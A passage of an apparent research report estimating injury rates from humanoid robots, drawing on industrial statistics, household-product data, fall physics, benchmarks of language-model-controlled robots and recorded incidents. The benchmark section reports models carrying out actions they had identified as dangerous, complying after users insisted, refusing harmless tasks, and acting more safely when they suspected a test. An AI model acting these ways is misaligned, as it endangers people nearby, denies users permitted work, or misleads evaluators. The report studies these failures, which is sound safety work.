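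Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than wheeled machines and pose a greater risk. Agility's chairman told the US Senate that safety "often lags behind technical ability" and argued for starting in controlled workplaces (Shelton, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). Starting there would suit Agility's business, but it would also let companies gather evidence about injuries among trained adults before they sell robots to families.

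Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, and the EU's Machinery Regulation begins to apply on January 20 of that year. Under the directive it replaces, Umbreit explains, an industrial arm sold without a tool or a specific task counts as an incomplete machine. Nobody may use the arm until a company has built it into a complete system and declared that the system meets the safety requirements. A humanoid that arrives ready to work would presumably count as complete, so its manufacturer would be responsible for that declaration.

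The regulation adds requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for protection against tampering. Shelton told the Senate that security researchers had found a way to remotely take over a Chinese humanoid sold in the US for less than $20,000. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This clearly includes systems that keep learning after the sale, but it is less clear whether it includes a network that the manufacturer trains once and then leaves unchanged, which may be how many humanoids detect people.

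### How far the rates apply to humanoids

A humanoid in a fenced area should be no more dangerous per hour than an ordinary industrial robot, and perhaps less, because it is weaker and slower than a welding arm. Ohio's rate of about one treated injury per 850,000 robot-hours is a reasonable starting point. But a new machine may have more faults, and each fault brings a person inside the fence. Unplugging a humanoid also does not make it safe to repair, because it carries its own battery.

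For humanoids that work beside people, the injury rate per robot-hour must account for the extra time people spend within reach. If someone is within reach of a fenced robot for 1% of its running time, as in the earlier warehouse example, Ohio's rate is one injury per 8,500 hours with someone within reach. The table applies that figure to robots that have people within reach for more of their running time.

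| Share of running time with a person in reach | Robot-hours per treated injury |
|---|---|
| 1% | 850,000 |
| 10% | 85,000 |
| 50% | 17,000 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a workplace that keeps using the robots. A worker who spent half of every shift within reach would have more than three times the usual warehouse injury rate, and the employer would probably notice and put the fence back. Repairing a large industrial arm is also more dangerous per hour than working near a slow humanoid. On the other hand, humanoids can fall on people, unlike the robots in Ohio. Also, 114 of the claims came from temporary employment agencies, whose workers often have little training, and companies that rent humanoids for short jobs may put them among similar workers.

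For humanoids in factories and warehouses, a range of one treated injury per 20,000 to 1 million robot-hours seems reasonable, with fenced robots closer to one per million. Deaths should remain rare for now. If 6,900 humanoids (the top of the earlier estimate for factories and warehouses) each run 4,000 hours a year, that is about 28 million robot-hours. At the death rate for industrial robots, they would cause about 0.06 deaths a year. Even at ten times that rate, the chance of no deaths in a given year would be 55%.

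These rates should not be applied to homes or public places. People there do not lock out the power before clearing a jam, and those within the robots' reach include children, who are smaller than the adults on whom the force limits are based.

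## Injuries from household products

Evidence from other household products suggests that a home humanoid will cause between one treated injury per 20 robot-years and one per 2,000. No single product has all of a humanoid's hazards, so the range draws on furniture that falls on children, mowers that move near people, and hoverboards whose batteries catch fire. Most American data on these injuries come from a sample of hospitals, which would probably miss nearly every injury caused by a few thousand robots.

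### How the injury surveillance system works

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products in the US, runs the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). CPSC groups hospitals that have an emergency department and at least six beds by size and region, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and draws a random sample from each group. Coders read the emergency records, give each product-related injury a product code and add a short description. Each case's weight is the number of injuries nationwide that it represents, and the national estimate is the sum of the weights.

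In 2024 the sample included 324 hoverboard injuries, which represented 10,600 nationwide, or about 33 each, according to Tark (2026), in *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns*. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, was 12%. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

10,600 ± 1.96 × 0.12 × 10,600, or about 8,100 to 13,100.

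Other estimates are much less precise. The interval for e-scooters that year runs from 34,000 to 124,000. CPSC considers an estimate unstable if it is below 1,200, comes from fewer than 20 cases or has a coefficient of variation above 33%.

*Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States* (Schroeder, 2026) estimates that 38.8 million people received medical treatment for product-related injuries in 2024, of whom 15.1 million went to an emergency department. Multiplying emergency department figures by about 2.6 therefore converts them to the "treated" grade used here, which includes clinics. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* notes that the product named in an injury record may not have caused the injury.

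NEISS collects about 400,000 records a year, and each represents roughly 38 injuries. If injuries from 10,000 home robots sent 20 people to emergency departments in a year, the sample would include about 0.5 of those cases on average, with about a 60% chance of including none.

Product codes can also hide which product was involved in an injury. According to USAFacts' *Just how dangerous are e-bikes?*, hoverboards shared a code with other powered scooters and skateboards until 2020, and e-bikes shared one with mopeds until 2024. CPSC staff followed up 31 injuries from 2024 that coders had filed under "scooters, unspecified" and found that 16 involved e-scooters. If humanoids have no code of their own, coders could file injuries involving them under toys or appliances. If hospital staff record only that the patient fell, nobody could link the injury to a robot.

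CPSC plans to replace its injury surveillance system, NEISS, by early 2027. The current system uses about 70 hospitals, has none in 14 states, and is slow to detect rare and new hazards, according to CPSC (2026). Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports that manual coding also produces tens of thousands of errors a year. The new version will collect about 2 million electronic records a year from 100 hospitals, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System*. Having five times as many records should make injuries from small robot fleets easier to detect, provided that the records mention the robot.

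### Falling furniture and televisions

A falling humanoid is more like a falling dresser than like most appliances. *Product Instability or Tip-Over Injuries and Fatalities* (Suchy, 2024) estimates that emergency departments treated about 17,800 people a year (95% interval 13,800 to 21,700) from 2020 to 2022 for injuries caused by furniture, televisions or appliances tipping over. Furniture was involved in 14,500 of these injuries a year, and televisions that fell without furniture caused 2,600.

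Suchy does not estimate how many of these products people own. If Americans have 300 million televisions at home and each home has ten pieces of tippable furniture, televisions and furniture each cause about one emergency visit per 100,000 items a year. The rate for humanoids would probably be much higher, because a walking robot can fall without anyone touching it, while furniture usually tips over only when someone climbs on it or pulls it.

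The deaths are more informative about how a fall can harm someone. CPSC knew of 217 deaths between January 2013 and July 2023, roughly one for every thousand emergency visits, and 155 of the dead were children. Half of the victims were crushed and remained under the object. Another 18% died of positional asphyxia, meaning that their body's position stopped them breathing.

Tip-over injuries and deaths have fallen by nearly half in ten years, which CPSC (2025) partly credits to its campaign to get people to anchor furniture to walls. Lighter televisions probably helped too. Injuries from tip-overs involving only a television dropped from 5,900 in 2017 to 2,200 in 2022, as flat screens replaced the last heavy tube sets. Manufacturers can also make walking robots lighter, though owners can't anchor them to walls.

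### Mowers and robot vacuums

Powered mowers send roughly 85,000 Americans to emergency departments each year. If about 80 million mowers are in use, that is about 106 visits per 100,000 mowers each year. If mowers run an average of 25 hours a year, there is about one visit per 24,000 hours of use.

A mower's blade is more dangerous than most things a humanoid will hold, but the person pushing the mower usually stands behind it and can keep children away. Mowers are also subject to safety rules. Since 1982, the blade of a new walk-behind mower has had to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle, and there is no equivalent rule for home humanoids.

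Robotic mowers are a closer match to humanoids, but there seems to be no American injury rate for them. Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs and reported in 2021 that the mowers almost always had to touch an animal before they reacted, and that some then injured it badly. A humanoid has better sensors, but a cat asleep behind it may be just as hard to detect.

Robot vacuums are too light and low to crush anyone, but they can trip people or catch their hair. In 2015, one in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. CPSC has no separate product code for robot vacuums, so their injury rate is unknown. Even if they had a code, CPSC doesn't publish estimates below 1,200 injuries. If 20 million robot vacuums are in use in the US, that minimum corresponds to 6 injuries per 100,000 robots, and CPSC would not publish an estimate for any lower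 rate.

### Hoverboards and battery fires

Hoverboards reached hundreds of thousands of homes before the public knew that their batteries could catch fire. CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) announced the recall of about 501,000 hoverboards on July 6, 2016. Shops had sold them for $350 to $900 since June 2015. By the time of the recall, there had been at least 99 reports of batteries overheating, smoking, burning or exploding.

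That is about one report per 5,000 boards. A robot fault that common would probably go unnoticed in a pilot. Among 1,000 robots, the expected number of incidents would be 0.2, and the chance of none would be 82%. Among 10,000 robots, there would be about two, which a company might dismiss as bad luck. A software fault could spread faster than a bad battery because an update can reach every robot in a day, but another update might fix it.

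Hoverboard fires continued to kill people after the recall. Tark lists 11 deaths in five hoverboard fires from 2017 to 2024, along with 15 from e-scooter fires and 19 from e-bike fires. One fire can kill a whole family, so fire deaths cluster more than tip-over deaths. Of 173 hoverboard fires and similar incidents that CPSC investigated, 105 happened while the board was charging or just afterwards.

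*Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (Bailey, Row and Kramer, 2025) gives the number of products in use, so rates can be calculated. It attributes nine deaths from 2019 to 2023 to e-scooter batteries over 3.6 million scooter-years (2.5 per million), and eight to batteries in a group of products, mostly hoverboards, over 32.7 million unit-years (0.24 per million). The hospital sample contained only two non-fatal e-scooter burns or shocks in those years, fewer than the deaths, which suggests that most such injuries went unrecorded.

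They also assume that e-scooters meeting the voluntary safety standard have one tenth the death rate of other e-scooters. Whether a mandatory standard would be worth its cost depends heavily on the missing data. They estimate benefits of 50 cents per dollar of cost based on the recorded incidents, but $3.47 if e-bikes are actually as deadly as e-scooters. Consumer Reports calls mandatory standards "long overdue".

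A humanoid would have a much larger battery than a hoverboard. A humanoid that draws 200 watts for four hours needs 800 watt-hours, while a typical hoverboard's battery holds 72. Better cells and electronics can make a large battery safer than a cheap small one, but a large battery releases more heat if it burns. Robots that recharge themselves may also charge at night, when the household is asleep.

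The table includes riding injuries as well as fires. The figures in the two fire rows are very rough because they are the few cases in the hospital sample multiplied by 40. The hoverboard rows use the combined number of hoverboards, Segways, electric skateboards and electric unicycles.

| Product and hazard | Emergency-treated injuries | Unit-years | Rate per 100,000 unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|
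| Televisions tipping over alone, yearly | 2,600 | 300 million (assumed) | 0.9 |
| Furniture tipping over, yearly | 14,500 | 1.3 billion (assumed) | 1.1 |
| Hoverboard group, battery fires and shocks, 2019–2023 | about 240 | 32.7 million | 0.7 |
| E-scooters, battery fires and shocks, 2019–2023 | about 80 | 3.6 million | 2.2 |
| Powered mowers, yearly | 85,000 | 80 million (assumed) | 106 |
| Hoverboards, all injuries, 2019–2023 | 103,400 | 32.7 million | 316 |
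| E-scooters, all injuries, 2021–2023 | 194,400 | 2.4 million | 8,200 |

Fires are rare compared with falls and collisions. They matter mainly for deaths.

### The energy of a falling robot

If a 30 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a complete fall releases

E = mgh = 30 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 265 joules.

The earlier figure of 235 joules for NEO is for a fall in which the robot's centre of mass stops about 0.1 metres above the floor. A falling 45 kg dresser with its centre of mass at 0.5 metres releases about 221 joules, so even a light humanoid falls with as much energy as furniture that can kill a small child. If the robot falls down a flight of stairs 2.7 metres high, the total rises to about 1,060 joules.

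In experiments in the 1940s, Elisha Gurdjian and colleagues fractured the skulls of adult cadavers with roughly 45 to 100 joules. The US military treats a flying fragment with 79 joules as hazardous. A falling robot releases several times as much energy, but only part of it goes into the person the robot hits. If a toddler 0.85 metres tall is standing 0.8 metres from the robot's feet, the robot reaches the child's head after tipping about 43 degrees, when it has released only 72 joules. It may then push the child to the floor and release much of the remaining energy. A child already sitting on the floor could receive a harder blow.

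Soft covers reduce the force of an impact by making it last longer. The average force is the energy absorbed divided by the stopping distance. If a head absorbs 50 joules over 5 mm, the average force is 10,000 newtons, while over 30 mm of padding it is about 1,700. Adult skulls typically fracture at between 2,000 and 5,000 newtons, so thick padding could prevent a fracture. It would help much less if the blow compressed it completely, or if the person's head then hit a tiled floor.

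A slow collapse can remove more of the danger. A robot that drops freely by 0.9 metres reaches 4.2 metres per second. If its joints resist the motion so that it sinks at a steady 0.45 metres per second, the descent takes two seconds and the robot has only about 3 joules of kinetic energy. Electric motors can provide some of this resistance without outside power. But a slow collapse works best if the robot folds at the knees and hips, and a robot that trips over a toy may topple sideways before it can fold.

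Neither measure makes the robot lighter, so a 30 kg robot lying on a 12 kg toddler still presses down with two and a half times the child's weight, even if it landed gently. Since many tip-over victims died underneath the object, a home robot should be able to detect that it is lying on someone and roll away. It should also be light enough for one adult to lift.

### Who would be near the robot

Young children and older people have the highest rates of product-related injury. Schroeder estimates that 11.5 of every 100 people received medical treatment for such an injury in 2024. The estimated rate was 15.3 per 100 for children aged 1 to 4, 18.4 for people aged 75 to 84, and 30.1 for people aged 85 or over. Children under 18 make up 22% of the population but suffered 44% of emergency-treated tip-over injuries.

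A robot could injure an old person without falling over, because a nudge that a younger adult would barely notice could make an 80-year-old fall and break a hip. Falls caused about 42,000 of the 59,900 product-related deaths in 2023, and most of the victims were elderly. People aged 60 and over also made about 4,200 of the yearly emergency visits for tip-overs in Suchy's data and accounted for 56 of the 217 deaths. Companies that sell humanoids as helpers for frail people would be placing the robots near the customers most easily hurt by them.

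People in a household are not trained to stay out of a robot's reach. Children may hang on its arms or try to ride it, and visitors may not know how to stop it. Children can quickly become the main users of a new machine, as they did with hoverboards, where those aged 5 to 14 suffered 68% of the injuries. Pets face the same hazards and can trip the robot, but NEISS records only human patients.

### A range for home humanoids

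Multiplying the emergency-department rates by 2.6 to include treatment elsewhere gives about one treated injury per 360 unit-years for mowers and one per 120 for hoverboards. A humanoid can fall, carries hot or sharp objects and may run for far more hours than either product, but it has no spinning blade and people are not supposed to ride it. One treated injury per 200 robot-years is a reasonable middle estimate, with a range from one per 20 to one per 2,000.

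The range roughly agrees with the workplace estimates. A home robot that runs four hours a day and injures someone once in 20 years causes one injury per 29,000 robot-hours, near the top of the range for humanoids in factories and warehouses. A robot that runs an hour a day and injures someone once in 2,000 years causes one per 730,000 robot-hours, close to the rate for fenced industrial robots in Ohio. At the middle estimate, American homes would need about 620,000 humanoids before emergency visits reached the 1,200 that CPSC requires for a stable estimate.

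The middle estimate could be too high because many owners will lose interest and leave the robot switched off, as people do with other gadgets. Early buyers may also supervise it closely, and a family is likely to stop using a robot that has hurt someone. Mower and hoverboard injuries also include strained backs and riding accidents that have no close equivalent for a humanoid.

This estimate could be too low because the comparison products are mature, while the first home humanoids will have faults that nobody has found yet. Better AI could also raise the yearly injury rate, because people would use the robot for more hours and trust it with knives, stoves and children.

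## Tests of robots controlled by language models

The best robot system in a leading simulated test of housework completed 48% of its tasks in 2026, up from 12% for the previous year's winner. Newer language models are better at recognising physical danger, but some carry out an action after identifying it as dangerous. None of the tests measures how often a failed task hurts someone, and an injury forecast depends on that number as much as on the failure rate.

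### Housework in simulation

Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* sets 100 household tasks in seven simulated homes, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, a torso that bends and two arms with grippers. It succeeds only if it meets every goal condition of the task before time runs out. The time limit is 1.5 times as long as people took to do the task by operating the same robot.

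*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, a report by the second-placed team (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), gives the official results. The organisers ran the leading entries on 20 undisclosed layouts of each task. The winner completed 48.2%, the second-placed team 41.2% and the sixth-placed team 28.9%. The 2025 winner completed 12.4% of 50 tasks, with a limit of twice the human time. The 2026 set includes all 50 of those tasks.

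The best team's failure rate therefore fell from 88% to 52% in a year. If it kept falling by the same proportion, it would reach 1% in about seven and a half years, around 2034. One year's change is a weak basis for a forecast, and language models improved so quickly in 2026 that the failure rate could reach 1% much sooner.

Most systems can sometimes complete far more tasks than they can complete reliably. In He and colleagues' own tests, their system averaged 40.9%, but it would have scored 79.5% if they had counted only the best attempt at each layout. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes another entry, which succeeded in 45.4% of 1,000 attempts but completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once. A video of a robot finishing a chore is therefore poor evidence of how often it would succeed.

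General-purpose language models can now control a robot without a specialised movement model. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control on 14 tasks that their own model did badly. Astra practised each task on other layouts, then wrote short programs that measured positions from the camera images and moved the arms. It met 64% of the goal conditions on average, against 11% for the specialised model. The team had picked tasks where Astra had the most room to improve on the specialised model's score. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the movements would take in real time, and each attempt cost tens of dollars.

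### Trials with real robots

The company Physical Intelligence tested its vision-language-action model in homes that were not in the training data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mobile robot with arms cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in these homes, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. This showed that a robot does not have to learn every home separately. But the model was not reliable at every task. In 2026, a version tuned for RoboDojo, a hard set of simulated tabletop tasks, completed only 7% of them.

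That result comes from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which also reports trials of Astra on eight real robots. Astra had written notes about each robot, and sometimes about the task, but no demonstrations to copy. Because there were so few trials, the last column of the table gives a range of plausible true success rates (the 95% Wilson interval).

| Task | Successes | Plausible success rate |
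|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 74% to 99% |
| Finding things in a room with a mobile robot | 9 of 23 | 22% to 59% |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 | 15% to 85% |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 | 0% to 26% |
| Unitree G1 humanoid, picking up and dropping an object | 2 of 3 | 21% to 94% |
| Unitree G1 humanoid, turning, approaching and stopping | 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |

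Even the best result in the table does not rule out a failure rate of one in four. On the humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt to move an object took more than an hour. An operator held an emergency stop throughout, so these trials could not show what happens without supervision.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in charge of a robot vacuum in an office, using tasks that were parts of a request to fetch butter. The robot had no arm, so poor gripping could not cause failures. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with planning routes in several steps and with social understanding, such as waiting for someone to take the butter. Versions with extra training for robots did no better. All of the models tested are now more than a year old.

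More recent results are still mixed. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robot maker Galbot, reports a 38.7% success rate on simulated household tasks when Astra worked with a movement model. In November, Google DeepMind released a new robot model, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as more dexterous, more reliable and safer than its predecessors.

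### Recognising danger

Google DeepMind introduced its ASIMOV safety tests in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which includes 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos based on American emergency department records from NEISS. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The models had to name the likely injury, judge its severity and predict whether a given action would help.

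GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right injury in 92% of the written scenarios. The best models were less accurate (74%) at judging how an action would change the risk. On video, accuracy fell by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. In a third test, the models had to point to objects in an image that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight. They broke the limits in 39% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, but a robot that has to react quickly may need one.

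*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested whether agents in a simulated home could plan tasks and refuse hazardous ones. The agents rarely refused, and a better language model improved their planning but hardly changed their safety awareness. Newer models have made progress but still make many mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,092 single scenes and 540 sequences of events. The best comparison model, Claude Opus 5.5, made a fully correct decision in 56% of the scenes and 62% of the sequences. These scores are not on the same scale as the ASIMOV scores, so the lower numbers do not mean that models got worse.

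In *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of household plans, 67% of unsafe tasks were hazardous only while the robot was carrying them out, 19% only afterwards, and 14% at both stages. A test that checked only the result would miss the largest group. Examples of safe plans helped all the models, but general safety rules helped only the proprietary ones.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024, journal version 2025), Andrew Hundt and co-authors tested whether language models would approve openly harmful or discriminatory robot behaviour in tasks such as home assistance, rescue and deciding how close to stand to someone. Some models accepted taking away a person's mobility aid, and some labelled mute people, but not able-bodied people, as untrustworthy. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably reject the most openly harmful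 requests. Discrimination can also injure people indirectly, for example if a rescue robot helps some groups later than others.

The models that move a robot's arms have almost no ability to refuse harmful instructions. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) reports that ten of thirteen movement models produced some movement in response to every harmful instruction. This shows that a refusal has to come from another part of the robot, but not that the arm would have hit anyone, because the test counted any movement as unsafe.

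### Acting on a danger the model has noticed

A model's answers in a chat can be a poor predictor of what it will do with a robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks, each with an innocent instruction and a hidden hazard. In one, the user asked the robot to move a knife off a cutting board, and the only free surface was a child's toy box. Each model received every task in six forms, ranging from a question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. If a model refused, the user insisted up to three times.

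| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe in control of the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Between 11% and 31% in all six forms | Same range |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less in all six forms | Same range |

All six models are recent, so the developer's training seems to matter more than the model's age. The three that became much more dangerous have openly available weights, so a robot maker can run them on its own hardware. In 73% of the unsafe episodes across all models, the model had already flagged the hazard. For example, DeepSeek's model wrote that pouring bleach into acid would release chlorine gas, then poured it and mentioned the gas in its report.

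When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot, it acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes, but in 54 others it declined at first and then complied when the user insisted. Among the models that did this, a simple reassurance was usually enough to make them comply. Parents and children will insist too, so a test without an insistent user would make such a model look much safer than it is at home.

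The two GPT models never complied with harmful requests, but they failed to complete 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks when they controlled a robot. Owners may not tolerate this and could switch to robots that refuse less often.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) found a similar split in tests with a simulated Unitree G1. Claude and Gemini models broke no safety rules in 500 turns per condition, while the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini broke them 34 times in one condition and 29 in another. A larger open model also broke none, but only because it refused 62% of commands. By the rule of three, when a model breaks no rules in 500 turns, its true violation rate could still be as high as one in 167 turns, at 95% confidence. A busy household could give that many commands in a few days.

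### Where failures arise

*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), by the team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, sorts the team's robot failures on 15 tasks by cause. It attributes about a third to clumsiness in picking things up or letting go. The next most common causes were doing steps in the wrong order and behaving oddly in unfamiliar situations. The table combines these causes with failures from the other tests.

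| Where the failure arises | Example | Would a better language model cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The robot goes to the place where a different task happens | Mostly |
| Unsafe plan | It puts a knife in a toy box | Mostly, if its training covers robot control |
| Wrong perception | It believes a mug is on its hook because the two overlap in the image | Partly |
| Clumsy movement | The gripper closes on empty air | Partly |
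| Lost balance | The robot falls backwards while squatting to reach the floor | No |

The BEHAVIOR results provide little evidence about misread instructions. Larchenko and colleagues' model, for example, is given a code for one of its 100 training tasks instead of the instruction.

A better language model can compensate for some clumsiness by detecting a failed grasp and trying again, which a movement model trained on flawless demonstrations seldom does, but it cannot give a robot a sense it lacks. In Larchenko and colleagues' tests, Astra had no touch or force readings, so it had to infer from images and finger positions whether the robot was holding something. On one real robot, the gripper blocked the only close view of a vase, and the attempt to put a flower in it failed. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm's camera to look at the vase and succeeded.

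A robot's balance depends mostly on its body and its fast control software. The simulated BEHAVIOR robot sometimes fell even though it has wheels. Larchenko and colleagues reduced the falls on long drives by limiting the robot's speed to 0.2 metres per second, a seventh of NEO's walking speed. A humanoid on legs is harder to balance, and a language model that needs seconds to respond is far too slow to stop it from falling.

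A better model may also make failures caused by delay worse, because larger models usually take longer to respond. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set. By the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds later, the egg had charred.

Clumsiness probably causes the most failures, but falls and unsafe plans are more likely to hurt someone. Much of the injury risk could therefore remain even if a language model eliminated most task failures.

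### From failed tasks to injuries

A test score can be converted into an injury rate with one extra number, the share of failures that injure someone:

**injuries per robot-year = tasks per year × failure rate × share of failures that injure someone**

A robot that does 40 tasks a day does 14,600 a year. If it succeeds at 99% of them, it fails 146 times a year. If one failure in 10,000 causes an injury that needs treatment, the robot causes 146 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.015 such injuries a year, or one every 68 years. A person operating the robot takes just under six minutes to do the average BEHAVIOR task. At that speed, 40 tasks would take about four hours, so the rate is roughly one injury per 100,000 robot-hours.

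Nobody has measured the share of failures that injure someone, and the result changes in direct proportion to it.

| Success rate | Failures per year | Injuries per year if 1 failure in 1,000 injures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (best BEHAVIOR entry, 2026) | 7,600 | 7.6 | 0.76 | 0.076 |
| 90% | 1,460 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 99% | 146 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 99.9% | 15 | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |

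The first row is unrealistic as a forecast, because nobody would give 40 tasks a day to a robot that fails at half of them. Early robots will do fewer tasks, and remote operators will prevent some failures.

The household-product comparison gave an estimate of one treated injury per 200 robot-years, with a range from one per 20 to one per 2,000. A robot with a 99% success rate would match the middle estimate if one failure in 29,000 caused such an injury. It would match the high end of the range at one failure in 2,900 and the low end at one in 290,000. The two methods are compatible only because the share of failures that cause injuries has not been measured and could be almost anything.

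A single share for all failures also hides which kinds are dangerous. Suppose 140 of the 146 failures are dropped or misplaced objects, which injure someone one time in a million, and the other six are falls, which injure someone one time in 1,000. Falls would then cause 98% of the roughly 0.006 injuries a year. Halving the number of falls would cut the injury rate almost in half, far more than halving the number of dropped or misplaced objects would.

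The formula also leaves out injuries from tasks the robot completes successfully, such as moving the knife to the toy box when a user asks. If one in a million successful tasks led to an injury, the 14,600 tasks a year would add another 0.014 injuries, about as many as all the failures cause in the original example.

The *SayDo* results give a rough idea of how much the choice of model could affect injury rates. If one task in 1,000 contained a hidden hazard, a robot would encounter about 15 a year. A model that acts unsafely in 80% of these cases would do so about 12 times a year, and a model that does so in 10% would do so 1.5 times. If one unsafe action in 100 injured someone, the rates would be 0.12 and 0.015 injuries per robot-year. These estimates are probably too high, because many real hazards leave a safe way to do the task, and the models in *SayDo* acted unsafely less often when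 they had one.

Manufacturers could measure the unknown share of failures that cause an injury by recording every failure and whether a person was close enough to be hurt. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one failure in 10,000 causes an injury would take 30,000 failures without an injury. At 146 failures per robot per year, about 205 robots would reach that total in a year.

### Months in one home

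A robot has many more chances to fail in a home than in a test. If it attempted 40 tasks a day and succeeded at 99% of them, it would get through about two days in three without a failure, and about one week in 17. Test software also restores the original scene before each attempt, but in a home the effects of a failure can remain. A puddle from a spill in the morning can make the robot or its owner slip in the afternoon.

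The robots in BEHAVIOR had 200 demonstrations of every task, and the test layouts mainly changed where things stood. Real families buy unfamiliar appliances, leave bags in doorways and ask for things that nobody demonstrated. Astra studied such situations in a simulated flat. Without demonstrations, the robot kept pushing a tap that it should have turned, and the sink overflowed. It also left a refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit. Astra chose these cases as illustrations, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

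Real hardware also wears and overheats, so it can't retry a task indefinitely as a simulated robot can. In the real-robot trials, a hand reached 62°C after repeated grasps, and an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers.

The simulated homes contain no residents, so the robot cannot bump into anyone. Google DeepMind designed its robot models to stop work when a person enters their operating area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". People can also misuse a robot or take control of it remotely, and tests of ordinary use do not cover the injuries that could result.

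Models may act more safely when their reasoning identifies a situation as a possible test. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning raised that possibility and in 39% of the others. The difference may have other causes, but if the possibility of a test made the model more careful, it would be more dangerous in a home than its test score suggests.

A robot could also improve with long use in one home. When Larchenko and colleagues moved Astra to a layout it had not practised on, it succeeded in 8 of 17 first attempts and learned from the failures by practising there. A household robot could learn to work in one kitchen in the same way, but it would make mistakes around the family while learning.

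## Recorded humanoid incidents and who must report them

Humanoid robots hurt at least seven people between November 2025 and October 2026, and four of them were children. Six of the seven were at a show, a rehearsal or a livestream where the robot was performing. There is no evidence that a language model selected the robot's movement in any of these cases. No law requires anyone to report most such injuries, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

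### Two kicks

On November 12, 2025, children from a nursery school in Xiangyang, in central China, gathered around a Unitree humanoid in a science museum. An operator moved the robot towards them, and its spinning kick hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. She lost four milk teeth, needed three stitches and still has a visible scar after five laser treatments, which makes this a serious injury on the scale used here. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) quotes a museum official as saying that the operator misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The girl's mother, who had watched the security video, said there was no barrier or warning line.

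The press first covered the injury in August 2026, when the family and the company that runs the museum could not agree on compensation. The company had offered 20,000 yuan (about $2,900) on top of medical costs, and the parents wanted 150,000. Days later the two sides settled on undisclosed terms, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). If the company had settled in the first month, the injury might never have become public.

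A milder injury became widely known within days because someone filmed it. On June 1, 2026, a humanoid doing a kung-fu routine at a botanical garden in Urumqi, in north-western China, kicked a boy in the stomach. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* reports that the robot was probably a Unitree G1, that the cause has not been established, and that the boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, adds that the routine was pre-programmed and that the boy did not need to stay in hospital.

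### A dated list

Many of the other cases come from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It collects news articles about AI and uses language models to classify them, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AI also writes the summaries, which can repeat the sensationalism of the original headlines. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) describes an attack on a woman in Tianjin who had held out her hand, but robotics researchers writing for AlterNet noted that people disagreed about whether the robot had attacked her or tripped.

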